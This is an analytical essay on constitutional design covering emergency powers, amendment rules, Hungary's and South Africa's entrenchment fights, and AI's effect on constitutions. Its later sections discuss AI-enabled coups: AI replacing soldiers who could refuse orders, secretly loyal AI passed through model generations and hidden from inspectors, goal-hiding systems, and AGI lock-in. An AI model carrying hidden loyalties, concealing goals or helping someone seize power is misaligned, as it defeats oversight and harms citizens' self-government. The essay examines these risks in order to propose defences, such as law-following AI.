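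His own design can let an emergency last too long or end one too soon. El Salvador's ruling party has 90 per cent of the seats in the Assembly, enough to meet any threshold on the schedule, and the Assembly has renewed its state of emergency against gangs more than forty times since 2022. In a divided parliament of 300, 61 members could end an emergency that was still needed.

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects that if frightened politicians can't resist repressive laws, as Ackerman argues, there is little reason to expect them to adopt a scheme that restrains them, or to keep it after an attack. This is a serious problem for the ordinary statute that Ackerman suggested for the United States, since a later Congress could repeal it by simple majority. It is less serious if the schedule is part of a constitution written in calmer times, because a panicked majority would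 have to amend the constitution to escape it.

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) complain that the scheme is vague, including about which powers the government would get. The complaint matters to drafters because a strict timetable gives little protection if the government can do anything in the first week.

Governments can also avoid the timetable by not declaring an emergency. The International Law Association's *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (2025) treats undeclared emergencies as a separate category. In spring 2020, Poland's government imposed a lockdown without formally declaring an emergency. A declaration would have postponed a presidential election that the government's candidate expected to win. The rising majority therefore works only if courts strike down emergency measures taken without a declaration.

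### Banning amendments during an emergency

Spain, Portugal, Estonia and Brazil forbid constitutional amendments during certain kinds of emergency. Such a ban would have forced Turkey's government either to lift its state of emergency before the 2017 constitutional referendum or to delay the vote until the emergency ended in July 2018.

The ban can also block changes that have nothing to do with the crisis. In February 2018 Brazil's president, Michel Temer, put the federal government in charge of security in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Brazil's constitution forbids amendments during such an intervention, so Congress could not vote on his pension amendment for the rest of the year. Temer probably lacked the votes anyway, and some critics suspected that he welcomed the excuse.

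A harder problem arises when an emergency reveals a fault in the constitution. In 2020 Brazil's constitutional limits on public borrowing restricted pandemic spending. Congress had declared a "public calamity", which does not trigger the ban on amendments, so it was able to pass one in about five weeks. The amendment relaxed the limits and lapsed automatically when the calamity ended. Under a stricter ban, the government would have had to break the limits or persuade a court to set them aside.

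A drafter can reduce this problem by banning permanent amendments during an emergency while allowing temporary ones. Parliament could still debate a permanent amendment during the emergency but hold the final vote at least three months after the emergency ends. Spain's constitution is stricter and does not let anyone begin the amendment process during an emergency.

### AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure

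On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

Ackerman had in mind attacks that come one at a time, whereas these cheap, automated attacks could continue for years. If the United States had declared an emergency under his schedule on 1 October 2026, renewing it would take a 60 per cent vote by 8 December and 80 per cent by April, even if the attacks continued. Ackerman warned that no legal structure would protect civil liberties if attacks became too frequent. Declaring an emergency should therefore require serious damage, such as hospitals losing power across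 a region, because AI-enabled attacks alone would justify a permanent emergency if they were sufficient grounds.

It may also be unclear at first whether an attack has happened. In the weeks before the FBI's warning, technology failures disrupted Microsoft and several federal agencies. Skinner reports that officials blamed most of them on technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident. A government could mistake a failed software update for an attack, or pretend to, and declare an emergency, so it should have to give its evidence to an opposition-led committee within the first week.

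A government may need some powers within hours, but American law already provides most of them:

| Possible need | Existing US law |
|---|---|
| Isolate infected federal systems | CISA can issue emergency directives to civilian agencies |
| Protect the power grid | After a presidential declaration, the energy secretary can give grid operators orders lasting up to 15 days, and can renew them |
| Remove attackers' software from private computers | A judge can issue a warrant, as one did in 2021 for hundreds of email servers |
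| Obtain an attacker's messages | Police can get a warrant, and a company may hand messages over voluntarily if lives are in danger |
| Cut off an attacker's access to an AI system | The company can close the account, but officials have no clear general power to order it |
| Shut down communications networks | A 1934 law allows it once the president proclaims a war or threat of war |

The main power the government lacks is the power to order an AI company to cut off an attacker. An ordinary statute could grant it and require a judge to review each order within days. Such an order would not help against someone running a model on their own machines. The 1934 law gives the president far more power than most cyberattacks would justify. None of the needs in the table requires the government to read everyone's messages, postpone an election or suspend the courts.

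Even a decree may be too slow for the first response to an AI-enabled attack. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically but keep human approval for payments. Operators can set up these defences in advance under ordinary law.

A fast-track amendment becomes useful when the constitution forbids a necessary defence. Under the rule in the earlier example, nobody may control more than a fifth of the country's computing power, but stopping an attack might require pooling much more than that for several weeks. The president could order the pooling by decree and decide alone when to end it. With a fast-track amendment, two thirds of all members of parliament could instead suspend the limit for 60 days, in two votes held three days apart.

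The amendment is safer if the government needs opposition votes to pass it. If one party already holds two thirds of the seats, the amendment offers little more protection than a decree and may offer less, since courts in many countries can annul a decree but not an amendment. El Salvador's experience shows that a fast track also needs firm limits. It should not be available for changes to elections, the courts, the amendment rule or the emergency provisions. Any extension beyond the 60 days should require the ordinary amendment procedure. Courts should be able to annul a temporary amendment that breaks these limits.

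Three days is still too long to wait during some attacks. The constitution could let the government pool the computers at once, for that purpose only. This permission would end on the fourth day unless parliament had passed the temporary amendment.

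## Testing the rules against someone with a decisive AI advantage

A supermajority requirement protects a constitution only if the votes are hard to get and officials refuse to act without them. An AI advantage could weaken both conditions. A president, party or company with such an advantage might win the supermajority, change the membership of the body that votes, find a lawful way round the text, or ignore the rule and rely on force.

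Politicians have done all of these things without AI. The law professor David Landau called the lawful methods "abusive constitutionalism" in a 2013 paper of that title. He meant using the procedures for changing a constitution to make a country much less democratic. He and Rosalind Dixon later extended the term to ordinary laws and court rulings, and argued that democracies are now more likely to erode through such steps than to fall to a military coup. Opponents struggle to fight these steps because the government can point out that it followed the rules.

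### Winning two thirds of the seats

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53 per cent of the vote and 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. That was five more than they needed to amend the constitution without other parties' votes. The amendment rule dated from the communist constitution of 1949 and required only one two-thirds vote. Scheppele called this the "magic two-thirds" in testimony to the US Helsinki Commission.

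The remaining barrier was a rule that an earlier government with a two-thirds majority had added in 1995, which required four fifths of parliament to approve the procedure for preparing a new constitution. To reach the necessary 309 votes, Fidesz would have needed the support of either the Socialists, who had 59 seats, or the far-right Jobbik, which had 47. Instead, Fidesz repealed the four-fifths rule by a two-thirds vote, and parliament adopted a new constitution in April 2011. *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (2018) calls the new constitution revolutionary in content, because it was illiberal, but not in procedure, because parliament mostly followed the old constitution's rules.

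Parliament also passed a new election law in 2011. The law cut the number of seats to 199, so a two-thirds majority became 133, and increased the bonus for the largest party.

| Election | Winner | Share of the vote | Seats | Seats beyond two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 263 of 386 | 5 |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 133 of 199 | 0 |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 133 of 199 | 0 |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 135 of 199 | 2 |
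| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 141 of 199 | 8 |

In Hungary's 2014 and 2018 elections, fewer than half the voters gave Fidesz the power to rewrite the constitution, because the electoral system gives the winner a bonus in seats. The same bonus helped Tisza, the new party led by Péter Magyar, defeat Fidesz in April 2026. Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that Fidesz won 38 per cent of the vote but only 26 per cent of the seats, and he calls the result a mirror image of 2022.

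A supermajority of seats is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it sounds, and AI persuasion threatens it more than it threatens most referendums. In 2014 and 2018, losing a single seat would have left Fidesz short of two thirds. If chatbots shifted support in a handful of close constituencies by the two or three points seen among American voters, they could turn an ordinary majority into one that can amend the constitution. A governing party could also use AI to look for the constituency boundaries and counting formula most likely to give it two thirds of the seats.

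### Changing the body that votes

When South Africa became a union in 1910, some Black and Coloured men in the Cape could vote alongside white men. ("Coloured" was the official term for people of mixed ancestry.) Parliament could take this right away only by a vote of two thirds of all members of both houses, sitting together. In 1936 it used such a vote to remove Black voters from the common roll. The National Party won power in 1948 and wanted to remove Coloured voters too, but it didn't have the two-thirds majority.

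1. In 1951 it passed the change by simple majorities, with the two houses sitting separately. The country's highest court annulled the law in 1952.
2. Parliament then declared itself a "High Court of Parliament" that could overrule the judges. The judges annulled that law as well.
3. Joint sittings in 1953 and 1954 failed to produce two thirds.
4. In 1955 parliament passed two ordinary laws. One raised the number of judges who heard constitutional cases to eleven. The other enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and changed how the provinces chose them, which gave the National Party 77 senators.
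5. In 1956 a joint sitting passed the change with the required majority. The enlarged court upheld it by ten votes to one.

With its 94 members in the 159-seat lower house, the National Party now had 171 of the 248 votes across both houses, five more than a two-thirds majority required. The two-thirds rule had not changed. The drafters had protected it but had let parliament change the Senate by ordinary law.

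A drafter can close this gap by protecting the size, selection and terms of every body named in the amendment rule as strongly as the rule itself. The court that settles disputes about amendments needs the same protection. So does the election law, though requiring a two-thirds vote to change it does little good if one party regularly wins two thirds of the seats, as in Hungary.

The South African government needed five years and several failures to find a method that the judges accepted. Those failures gave its opponents warning. War veterans held mass protests, and women formed the Black Sash to oppose the Senate law. With much better AI, a government could test each method in advance on a detailed model of how the judges reason, and try only the one most likely to succeed. Its opponents would get less warning, although in South Africa opponents had five years of warning and still could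 not save the Coloured vote.

### Finding lawful ways round the text

The most obvious way round an amendment rule is to replace the whole constitution. Landau and Dixon's *Constraining Constitutional Change* (2015) examines this problem. According to a review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, even fail-safe limits on amendment would leave this option open. A drafter can make replacement at least as hard as the hardest amendment procedure, but the rule that does so needs double entrenchment, which Hungary's four-fifths rule lacked.

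Other ways round the text are harder to see because they depend on several provisions working together. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) describes one in Fidesz's constitution. A three-member Fiscal Council had to approve the national budget, and if parliament had no budget by 31 March, the president could dissolve it and call an election. Each provision seems reasonable by itself, since many countries have independent budget watchdogs and budget deadlines. But Fidesz had chosen the president and appointed all three council members, for terms ending in 2029, 2031 and 2034, so the president and two council members could bring down an elected government every spring.

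A constitution and thousands of statutes contain far more combinations of provisions than any team of lawyers can check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, lists finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards as one way someone seeking power could use advanced AI.

An abuser would have an advantage even if both sides had equally good AI, because the abuser needs to find only one loophole and can often exploit it with a simple majority, while defenders have to find every loophole and may need a supermajority to close each one. A very rigid constitution increases this advantage. Courts can reduce it if the constitution lets them judge the combined effect of several laws and the abuser has not already chosen the judges.

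### Ignoring the rule by force

A leader who ignores the amendment rule still needs people to carry out his orders, including soldiers to guard the buildings, officials to pay the soldiers, and technicians to keep the networks running. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that this dependence spreads power through society even under dictators, and that AI could end that dependence in three ways.

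AI systems could replace soldiers and officials and obey a single leader. The most worrying case is a military that hurriedly buys autonomous weapons in a crisis. If developers train the weapons to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, the weapons may carry out an illegal order.

A company's chief executive could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until some of those successors ran the army's equipment. Parliament could follow every procurement rule and still give him control of the army. Researchers have already built demonstration systems that hide a goal until they can act on it.

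A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI systems for themselves. This would give them better strategy, persuasion, legal advice, hacking and weapons design than anyone else. It would also help them install systems loyal to them and hide that loyalty from inspectors.

Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 about systems that would surpass the best human experts in these fields. The first two dangers also depend on governments and armies adopting such systems widely.

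The most important of these changes for a constitution is the loss of people who can refuse, because only they can enforce amendment rules. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 officers, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all of them comply is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If AI does the work of 95 of them, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Using a thousand copies of one AI system hardly changes the calculation, because the copies will usually all make the same decision. Real officers influence one another, so the true figures could be much higher or lower.

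People can also refuse orders in quieter ways than mutiny. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points to officials and soldiers who delay unlawful orders, as in South Korea in 2024, and to the ordinary friction of a large bureaucracy. According to Scheppele, Orbán's people had ordered documents shredded, but after the 2026 Hungarian election, copies leaked from one ministry after another. An AI system given the same orders might simply have deleted the files.

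### Reasons to doubt the threat

Rivals may close the gap, since an opposition party can often rent the same AI model as the government, and even small open models can be made persuasive. Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is much greater when one project is far ahead. But they expect the leader to pull further ahead once AI can do AI research, and they think executives or officials could abuse their position even if several companies were evenly matched.

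An advantage may also be brief, but that is reassuring only if changing the constitution takes longer than the advantage lasts. Fidesz adopted a new constitution about a year after winning an election, and El Salvador's ruling party abolished presidential term limits in one night. A six-month advantage would probably not be enough to amend a constitution that requires approval by two parliaments with an election in between. It could still be enough to pack a court or change the election law, and those changes would outlast the advantage.

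A third doubt is that constitutional text has always depended on people willing to defend it. The Cape's voters kept their protection while independent judges enforced it, and lost it once the government had enlarged the court. In Hungary, by contrast, Fidesz lost to Tisza despite having shaped the election rules and most of the media. Südosteuropa-Gesellschaft (2026), a German association for the study of south-eastern Europe, notes that the playing field was highly uneven, but Tisza still won the largest victory of any single party since Hungary became a democracy. Turnout was 79 per cent, and Orbán conceded quickly.

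If a constitution's survival depends more on the people who defend it than on its text, an AI advantage in persuasion or legal analysis may add only a little to what ambitious politicians can already do. AI that replaces soldiers and officials could add more, because there may then be no soldiers to side with a public that resists. This possibility also has the least historical evidence, since no government has yet ruled without human soldiers and officials.

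### Which defences help against which method

Landau concluded in 2013 that the existing defences against abusive constitutionalism were either hard to use or easy to avoid, which is still a fair warning. Each defence below is useful against some methods but nearly useless against others.

| Defence | Winning the votes | Changing the voting body | Lawful loopholes | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal AI for opposition, courts and legislature | Some help | Earlier warning | Most useful here | Little help |
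| Vetoes held by bodies chosen in different ways | Most useful here | Helps if each body's membership is protected | Some help | Little help |
| Delay | Helps if it outlasts the advantage | Gives time to resist | Gives time to close the loophole | None |
| Several suppliers of government AI | Little help | None | Some help, if their systems check each other | Most useful here |

**Equal access.** Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their systems' capabilities with several independent groups. Forethought suggests giving legislators and judges training, purpose-built tools and technical experts. A constitution could go further and require that when the executive obtains a system for legal or political analysis, opposition parties and the highest court get an equally capable one at the same time. Timing matters because a recent US executive order gives parts of the government access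 to new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. That lead would matter a great deal if an amendment could pass overnight, though little if the procedure took years.

The duty should cover legal and budget analysis but exclude hacking and weapons design, because spreading those abilities is itself dangerous. The duty is also weaker if one company supplies the government, the opposition and the court, because a hidden loyalty in its system would affect all three, and the company would gain more influence than any of them.

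When an amendment needs the agreement of several bodies, how differently they are chosen matters more than how many there are. Suppose an abuser has a 60 per cent chance of winning over each of three bodies. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of winning all three is 22 per cent. If one campaign sways the same voters in all three elections, it could be close to 60 per cent. A drafter might combine a parliament elected all at once, a chamber elected region by region over several years, and a referendum. None of the three should be able to change who sits or votes in another.

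**Delay.** A waiting period should be longer than the advantage is likely to last and should include an election. It is less useful against someone whose lead is growing, and may even help them by giving them time to prepare. A leader who is willing to use force will ignore the waiting period.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from more than one provider and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The second rule matters more, because one commander could control systems from five suppliers. Buying from several companies also achieves little if they all build on the same underlying model. Even a well-divided force is not completely safe, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene. The other units therefore need a separate chain of command and a duty to resist.

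Forethought adds that some uses of force could require approval from several people, and that the government should log its use of AI and automatically send suspicious cases to an oversight body. AI companies are badly placed to do this monitoring, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. The law should therefore require the logs, rather than leaving this to the contract.

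All these defences are easier to adopt before anyone knows who will hold the advantage. Davidson and colleagues make this argument about powerful leaders, who have good reason to want protection from one another while the outcome is uncertain. A party that already has the best AI has much less reason to agree to them.

### When entrenchment protects whoever captured the system first

Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to protect its policies and appointees from later governments. *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes how Fidesz widened the use of cardinal laws, which need a two-thirds vote to pass or change. By OSW's count, the constitution reserved about 35 areas for these laws, ranging from family policy to taxation. Fidesz also gave its appointees terms of six, nine or twelve years, so many of them could outlast a four-year parliament.

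A new government with an ordinary majority could have changed very little of this, but Tisza could because it held 141 of 199 seats, according to Uitz's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*. In June 2026 it amended the constitution to limit prime ministers to eight years in office. On 13 July it passed the 17th amendment, a much larger package, by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026).

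| Change in 2026 | Who loses power |
|---|---|
| Eight-year lifetime limit for prime ministers | Orbán at once, Magyar later |
| Early end to President Tamás Sulyok's term | A Fidesz appointee |
| Nine-year terms and an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges | Four of 15 judges, including the court's president |
| Constitutional Court may again fully review budget and tax laws | The governing majority |
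| No Fiscal Council veto over the budget | Fidesz appointees now, any future budget watchdog later |
| Public finances, state assets and farmland sales no longer need cardinal laws | Any opposition with more than a third of the seats |
| Twelve-year limit for members of parliament, counting past terms | Mainly Fidesz, since Tisza is a new party |

Before the vote, Scheppele expected Sulyok to send such an amendment to the Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz had chosen. Instead, he signed it on 18 July. Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) quotes him as having "no constitutional means" of opposing an amendment that he thought violated constitutional principles. Fidesz had itself barred the court in 2013 from reviewing the substance of amendments, and that rule now also protected amendments passed by the two-thirds majority that succeeded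 it.

People disagree about whether Tisza has restored the constitution or captured it in turn. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, argues that winning an election entitles a party to govern but not to hollow out institutions. Verfassungsblog's *Two-Thirds Majority Is Essential but Not Enough* (2026) welcomed the result the day after the election but warned that a constitutional majority might repeat the old regime's exclusionary lawmaking. Supporters reply that officials Fidesz had installed could otherwise have paralysed the new government.

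A useful test is whether a change also binds the people who made it. Stronger review of budgets and the limit on prime ministers pass this test. The limit on members of parliament does poorly because it affects their opponents almost entirely. Removing a president by amendment is harder to judge. Scheppele makes a strong case that President Sulyok would have obstructed reform, but the next party with two thirds of the seats can now cite his removal as a precedent.

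Whether strong entrenchment protects democracy or its opponents depends on who holds power when it takes effect. If repealing the four-fifths rule had itself required a four-fifths vote, Fidesz could not have replaced the constitution alone in 2011. But if Fidesz had put a four-fifths rule into its own constitution, Tisza would have needed 160 votes to amend it in 2026 and fallen 19 short.

Davidson and colleagues fear that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by using AI systems to preserve their goals. This would be lock-in, in which some feature of society becomes very unlikely to change for a long time. If one person controlled the army and the administration so completely, an easy amendment rule would not help, because no later majority could use it. An easy rule is valuable after a partial capture like Hungary's, when the opposition can still win an election. Drafters who fear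 total capture should therefore want protections that are strong from the start, while those who expect partial capture should worry more about being unable to undo it.

They can reduce the conflict between these aims in several ways:

- **Match the majority.** A parliament should not be able to set a threshold higher than the majority that voted for it. Fidesz, with 68 per cent of the seats, could then not have required four fifths for later changes.
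- **Make new entrenchment provisional.** A newly entrenched provision could lapse into ordinary law unless the next parliament confirms it after an election. This would give voters a chance to reject a winner's attempt to protect its own position, but it would also expose a sound protection to one more vote.
- **Entrench limits, not office-holders.** The constitution can protect the independence of a court or an AI inspectorate while staggering appointments, so that no single parliament chooses most of the members.

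Hungary is about to face this choice again. On 4 December 2026 the government published a draft law on preparing a new constitution, which is open for public comment until 15 January. A 40-member body would assist, with 10 members from the governing party, 6 from the opposition groups in parliament and 4 from parties outside it (Molnár 2026, *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*). Civic organisations, legal bodies and universities would nominate the other 20. Magyar expects the work to take about a year and end in a referendum. The political scientist Gábor Török sees self-restraint in the plan, but points out that the body will have no power to decide and that the government will write the final text (Gábor 2026, *Így készül az új alkotmány*).

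Tisza also plans a more proportional election system that would make it harder for one party to win a constitutional majority, according to HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026). If seats had matched vote shares in 2026, Tisza would have won about 105 seats, 28 short of the number needed to amend the constitution.

Such a system would remove the weakness that Fidesz exploited in 2010. It would also make a constitution written by a party with 53 per cent of the vote much harder to amend than the one it replaced. Tisza has a reason to want this, because research cited by Scheppele found that over the last thirty years, 90 per cent of democracies that recovered from a period of autocratic rule suffered another within five years. But the same rigidity would preserve any mistake or partisan advantage in Tisza's text. Requiring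 at least one opposition party to agree before the referendum would reduce that risk. However, if no other party could supply the votes, Fidesz would be able to bargain over the removal of its own system.

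## Deciding how far AI systems may enforce the constitution

Every protection described so far depends on people to enforce it. Even an eternity clause lasts only while judges uphold it and officials obey their rulings. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that advanced AI could take over enforcement and keep a set of rules in force for millions of years. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

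They define lock-in as a sharp narrowing of the ways some feature of the future might turn out. On this definition, a rule can be locked in even if rulers are able to change it, as long as they almost certainly never will.

### How the rules would last

The argument starts with reliable data storage. A computer can keep several copies of the same data, compare them regularly and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and the majority of eleven about once in two billion. A fire can destroy every copy in a building at once, so the institution would keep copies in many places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort could then destroy them all.

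The drafters of a constitution could spend months discussing hard cases with an AI system, and the institution could store that system along with the text. Later generations could then consult the system about new cases, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology creates.

Developers would also have to align the system, which means making it reliably pursue its intended goal of upholding the rules. They could test it in simulated crises and, if research on interpreting AI systems succeeds, inspect its reasoning directly.

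An aligned system might still drift from its goal as it learned about the world. Finnveden and colleagues propose using fresh copies of the original system to detect this. Suppose that after a century the working system approves a new kind of police scanner. The institution starts several copies, which have no record of the past hundred years, and gives them the relevant facts in different orders. If the copies reject the working system's reasoning, the institution can reset that system. If their answers depend on the order of the facts, the institution knows that its method of judging is unreliable.

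Finally, the institution needs enough power to stop challengers. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. AI systems do every essential job, so nobody can bring it down by going on strike. It watches people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival institution, or escaping into space. In the extreme case, it could assign one AI system to watch each person.

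They argue that AGI would make all this feasible, but say little about how likely it is. They consider the arguments about storage and dominance solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift because they cannot rule out every way a system's values might change. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it by giving up economic growth and new technology.

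### Asking the founders

The philosopher William MacAskill applies this argument to a constitution in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant country, company or alliance could proceed as follows:

1. Align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give it the power to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building all military and police AI to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes.
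3. Store copies of the AGI in several places.
4. Reload the original to check that later systems keep their goals as they learn.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, to explain the US Constitution. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive.

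Madison and Hamilton disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution let Congress create a national bank. Congress created one anyway. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating another because he thought long practice had settled the question. A copy of Madison from 1791 would presumably have rejected that law. If the copy learned what had happened since and also changed its mind, the institution would have to decide whether the change was drift or a sensible response to new facts. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the original goal. An AGI with a single reading of the constitution would avoid the founders' disagreement, but only because whoever trained it had chosen that reading in advance.

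### The sources of change it would remove

| Source of change | Example | Under AI enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| New judges | South Africa's government enlarged the highest court in 1955 | Appointments no longer affect what the constitution means |
| Reinterpretation | The US Supreme Court extended the Fourth Amendment to wiretaps in 1967 | Fresh copies return to the original reading |
| Official discretion | Korean soldiers carried out orders half-heartedly in 2024 | AI systems apply the rules in every case |
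| Generational turnover | By Jefferson's figures, half of all adults died within 19 years | The enforcer does not age or retire |
| Revolt or replacement | Americans replaced the Articles of Confederation | Automated police and soldiers can prevent it |

Generational turnover may matter less than the others. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, and an army of AI systems loyal to one leader could prevent many of those too. However, Finnveden and colleagues also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

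### Whether constitutions need imperfect enforcement

Some of these sources of change have helped countries escape bad rules. A strict AI enforcer would have upheld the unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation, so the US Constitution could not have taken effect with only nine states' approval. That Constitution required the return of people who had escaped from slavery. Many northern officials and juries refused to cooperate, and perfect enforcement would have sent more people back to slavery.

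Imperfect enforcement has also done great harm. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, banned racial discrimination in voting, but southern states evaded it for most of the next century. An enforcer that applied the amendment strictly could have protected millions of Black voters.

The evidence that loose enforcement helped constitutions survive is indirect, because nobody can compare real constitutions with a perfectly enforced one. The earlier yearly-loss illustration suggests how much loose enforcement could matter. An outdated clause stayed in force for 50 years on average under the three-quarters rule. If courts also had a 10 per cent chance each year of fixing the clause by reinterpreting it, the average wait would fall to about eight years. An AI enforcer that always returned to the original reading would bring the wait back to 50 years.

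A drafter who wants strict enforcement therefore needs an easier amendment rule. In the same illustration, a two-thirds rule without help from the courts gives an average wait of ten years, close to that of a three-quarters rule with flexible courts.

### Objections and replies

Finnveden and colleagues agree that alignment is unsolved, but they expect that enough time and effort would solve it. They add that the solution need not be perfect, since a system could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction without judging every borderline case as its makers would. If nobody solves alignment, they think misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world, so ordinary politics would not survive then either.

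This reply gives a drafter no reason to hand over enforcement while the problem remains unsolved. People can amend an ordinary clause once they notice a mistake in it, but a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal might prevent the amendment.

**The rules may be ambiguous in new situations.** The copies could discuss a hard case, and a central interpreter could then settle it for every system. If they still disagreed, the institution could choose a safe option and avoid the subject in future. At the extreme, it could stop the philosophical and technological progress that raises such questions. That would keep the rules stable, but a country would lose far more by banning new ideas than it would gain from, for example, an unambiguous privacy clause.

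**Rivals may compete.** A reader commenting on Forethought's summary suggested that several AI institutions with conflicting values might fight or evolve, which would leave the future open. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a dominant institution. MacAskill also considers a world without one, where countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to obey it, or each could hold its territory indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. But he notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only for a time. *How to make the future better* describes how one country or company could later become dominant by using a temporary technological lead to seize resources in space and outgrow everyone else.

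Finnveden and colleagues concede that few people may want rules they cannot later change, but point out that some authoritarian leaders have wanted lasting influence and that many people might want a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation. People could also become locked into rules gradually, without ever choosing this outright.

MacAskill calls this gradual process "lock-in escape velocity". A government that has secured its power for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Ten such steps would cover more than 10,000 years. The chance of completing all ten is 90 per cent if each step has a 99 per cent chance of success, but only 35 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. The process therefore works only for rulers who are extremely good at keeping power, or who get better at it over time.

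### Enforcing the procedure instead of the outcome

An enforced constitution could still leave people free to change it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except the ones people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. A summary of an interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, reports that MacAskill would similarly lock in a way of deliberating and leave the outcome open.

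Suppose a constitution bans mass surveillance, and large majorities later vote to repeal the ban. An AI system that enforces the ban itself must block the repeal, while one that enforces only the amendment procedure accepts the repeal if the vote followed the rules.

An AI system that enforced only the procedure would still prevent some abuses. For example, it could have put Oklahoma's overdue convention question on the ballot. But it would probably have accepted El Salvador's faster amendment route, which won the required votes in two successive assemblies. In Honduras, it would have had to overrule the country's highest court to keep the ban on re-election in force.

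The two kinds of enforcement also overlap, because someone must define a fair vote. MacAskill expects people will be able to choose the preferences of the AI beings they create, and perhaps those of their children. If a ruling party could create millions of loyal voters, even a system that counted every vote correctly would keep that party in power indefinitely. The enforcer would also have to protect free elections and the rules on who may vote, and both raise the same problems of interpretation as a ban on surveillance.

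Even a well-designed system could have aims that conflict. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution with three aims: to keep its power, to obey the population and to leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology leads people to want a different institution, the existing one must give up one of these aims. A drafter who wants people to remain in charge has to specify that the enforcer gives up its power in such a conflict.

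### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A more modest proposal leaves enforcement mostly to people. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse unlawful orders and methods but otherwise serve the people they work for. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that governments verify that agents will do this before giving them any power. These agents would follow current law, so a constitutional amendment would change their behaviour too.

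Part of the argument is that punishment restrains AI less than it restrains people. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's sight. The prisoner could sue the warden even in an American state that is itself immune from lawsuits. If an AI warden deceived the staff in the same way, there might be nobody to sue.

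Law-following AI could also replace some of the protection that human refusal provides. In the earlier example of an unlawful order requiring 100 officers, the chance that all would comply rose to 90 per cent once obedient AI did the work of 95 of them. If that AI instead had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of full compliance would fall to 9 per cent. But nearly all the protection would then depend on how one system interprets the law. The AI would also refuse only unlawful orders, whereas a soldier may refuse a lawful order he considers immoral.

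O'Keefe and colleagues discuss several ways to decide which reading the agents should follow:

| Whose reading | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's own judgement | It can act at once | It may reach conclusions that hardly any lawyer accepts |
| The AI's prediction of a court's ruling | It relies on a human authority | Many limits on the executive never reach a court |
| The president's | US presidents can already bind the executive branch to their interpretations | The agents might obey the person they are supposed to restrain |
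| A single judge's | It gives a quick, clear answer | One mistaken judge could redirect every agent in the country |
| A panel of randomly chosen judges | It is harder to manipulate | It takes time to convene |

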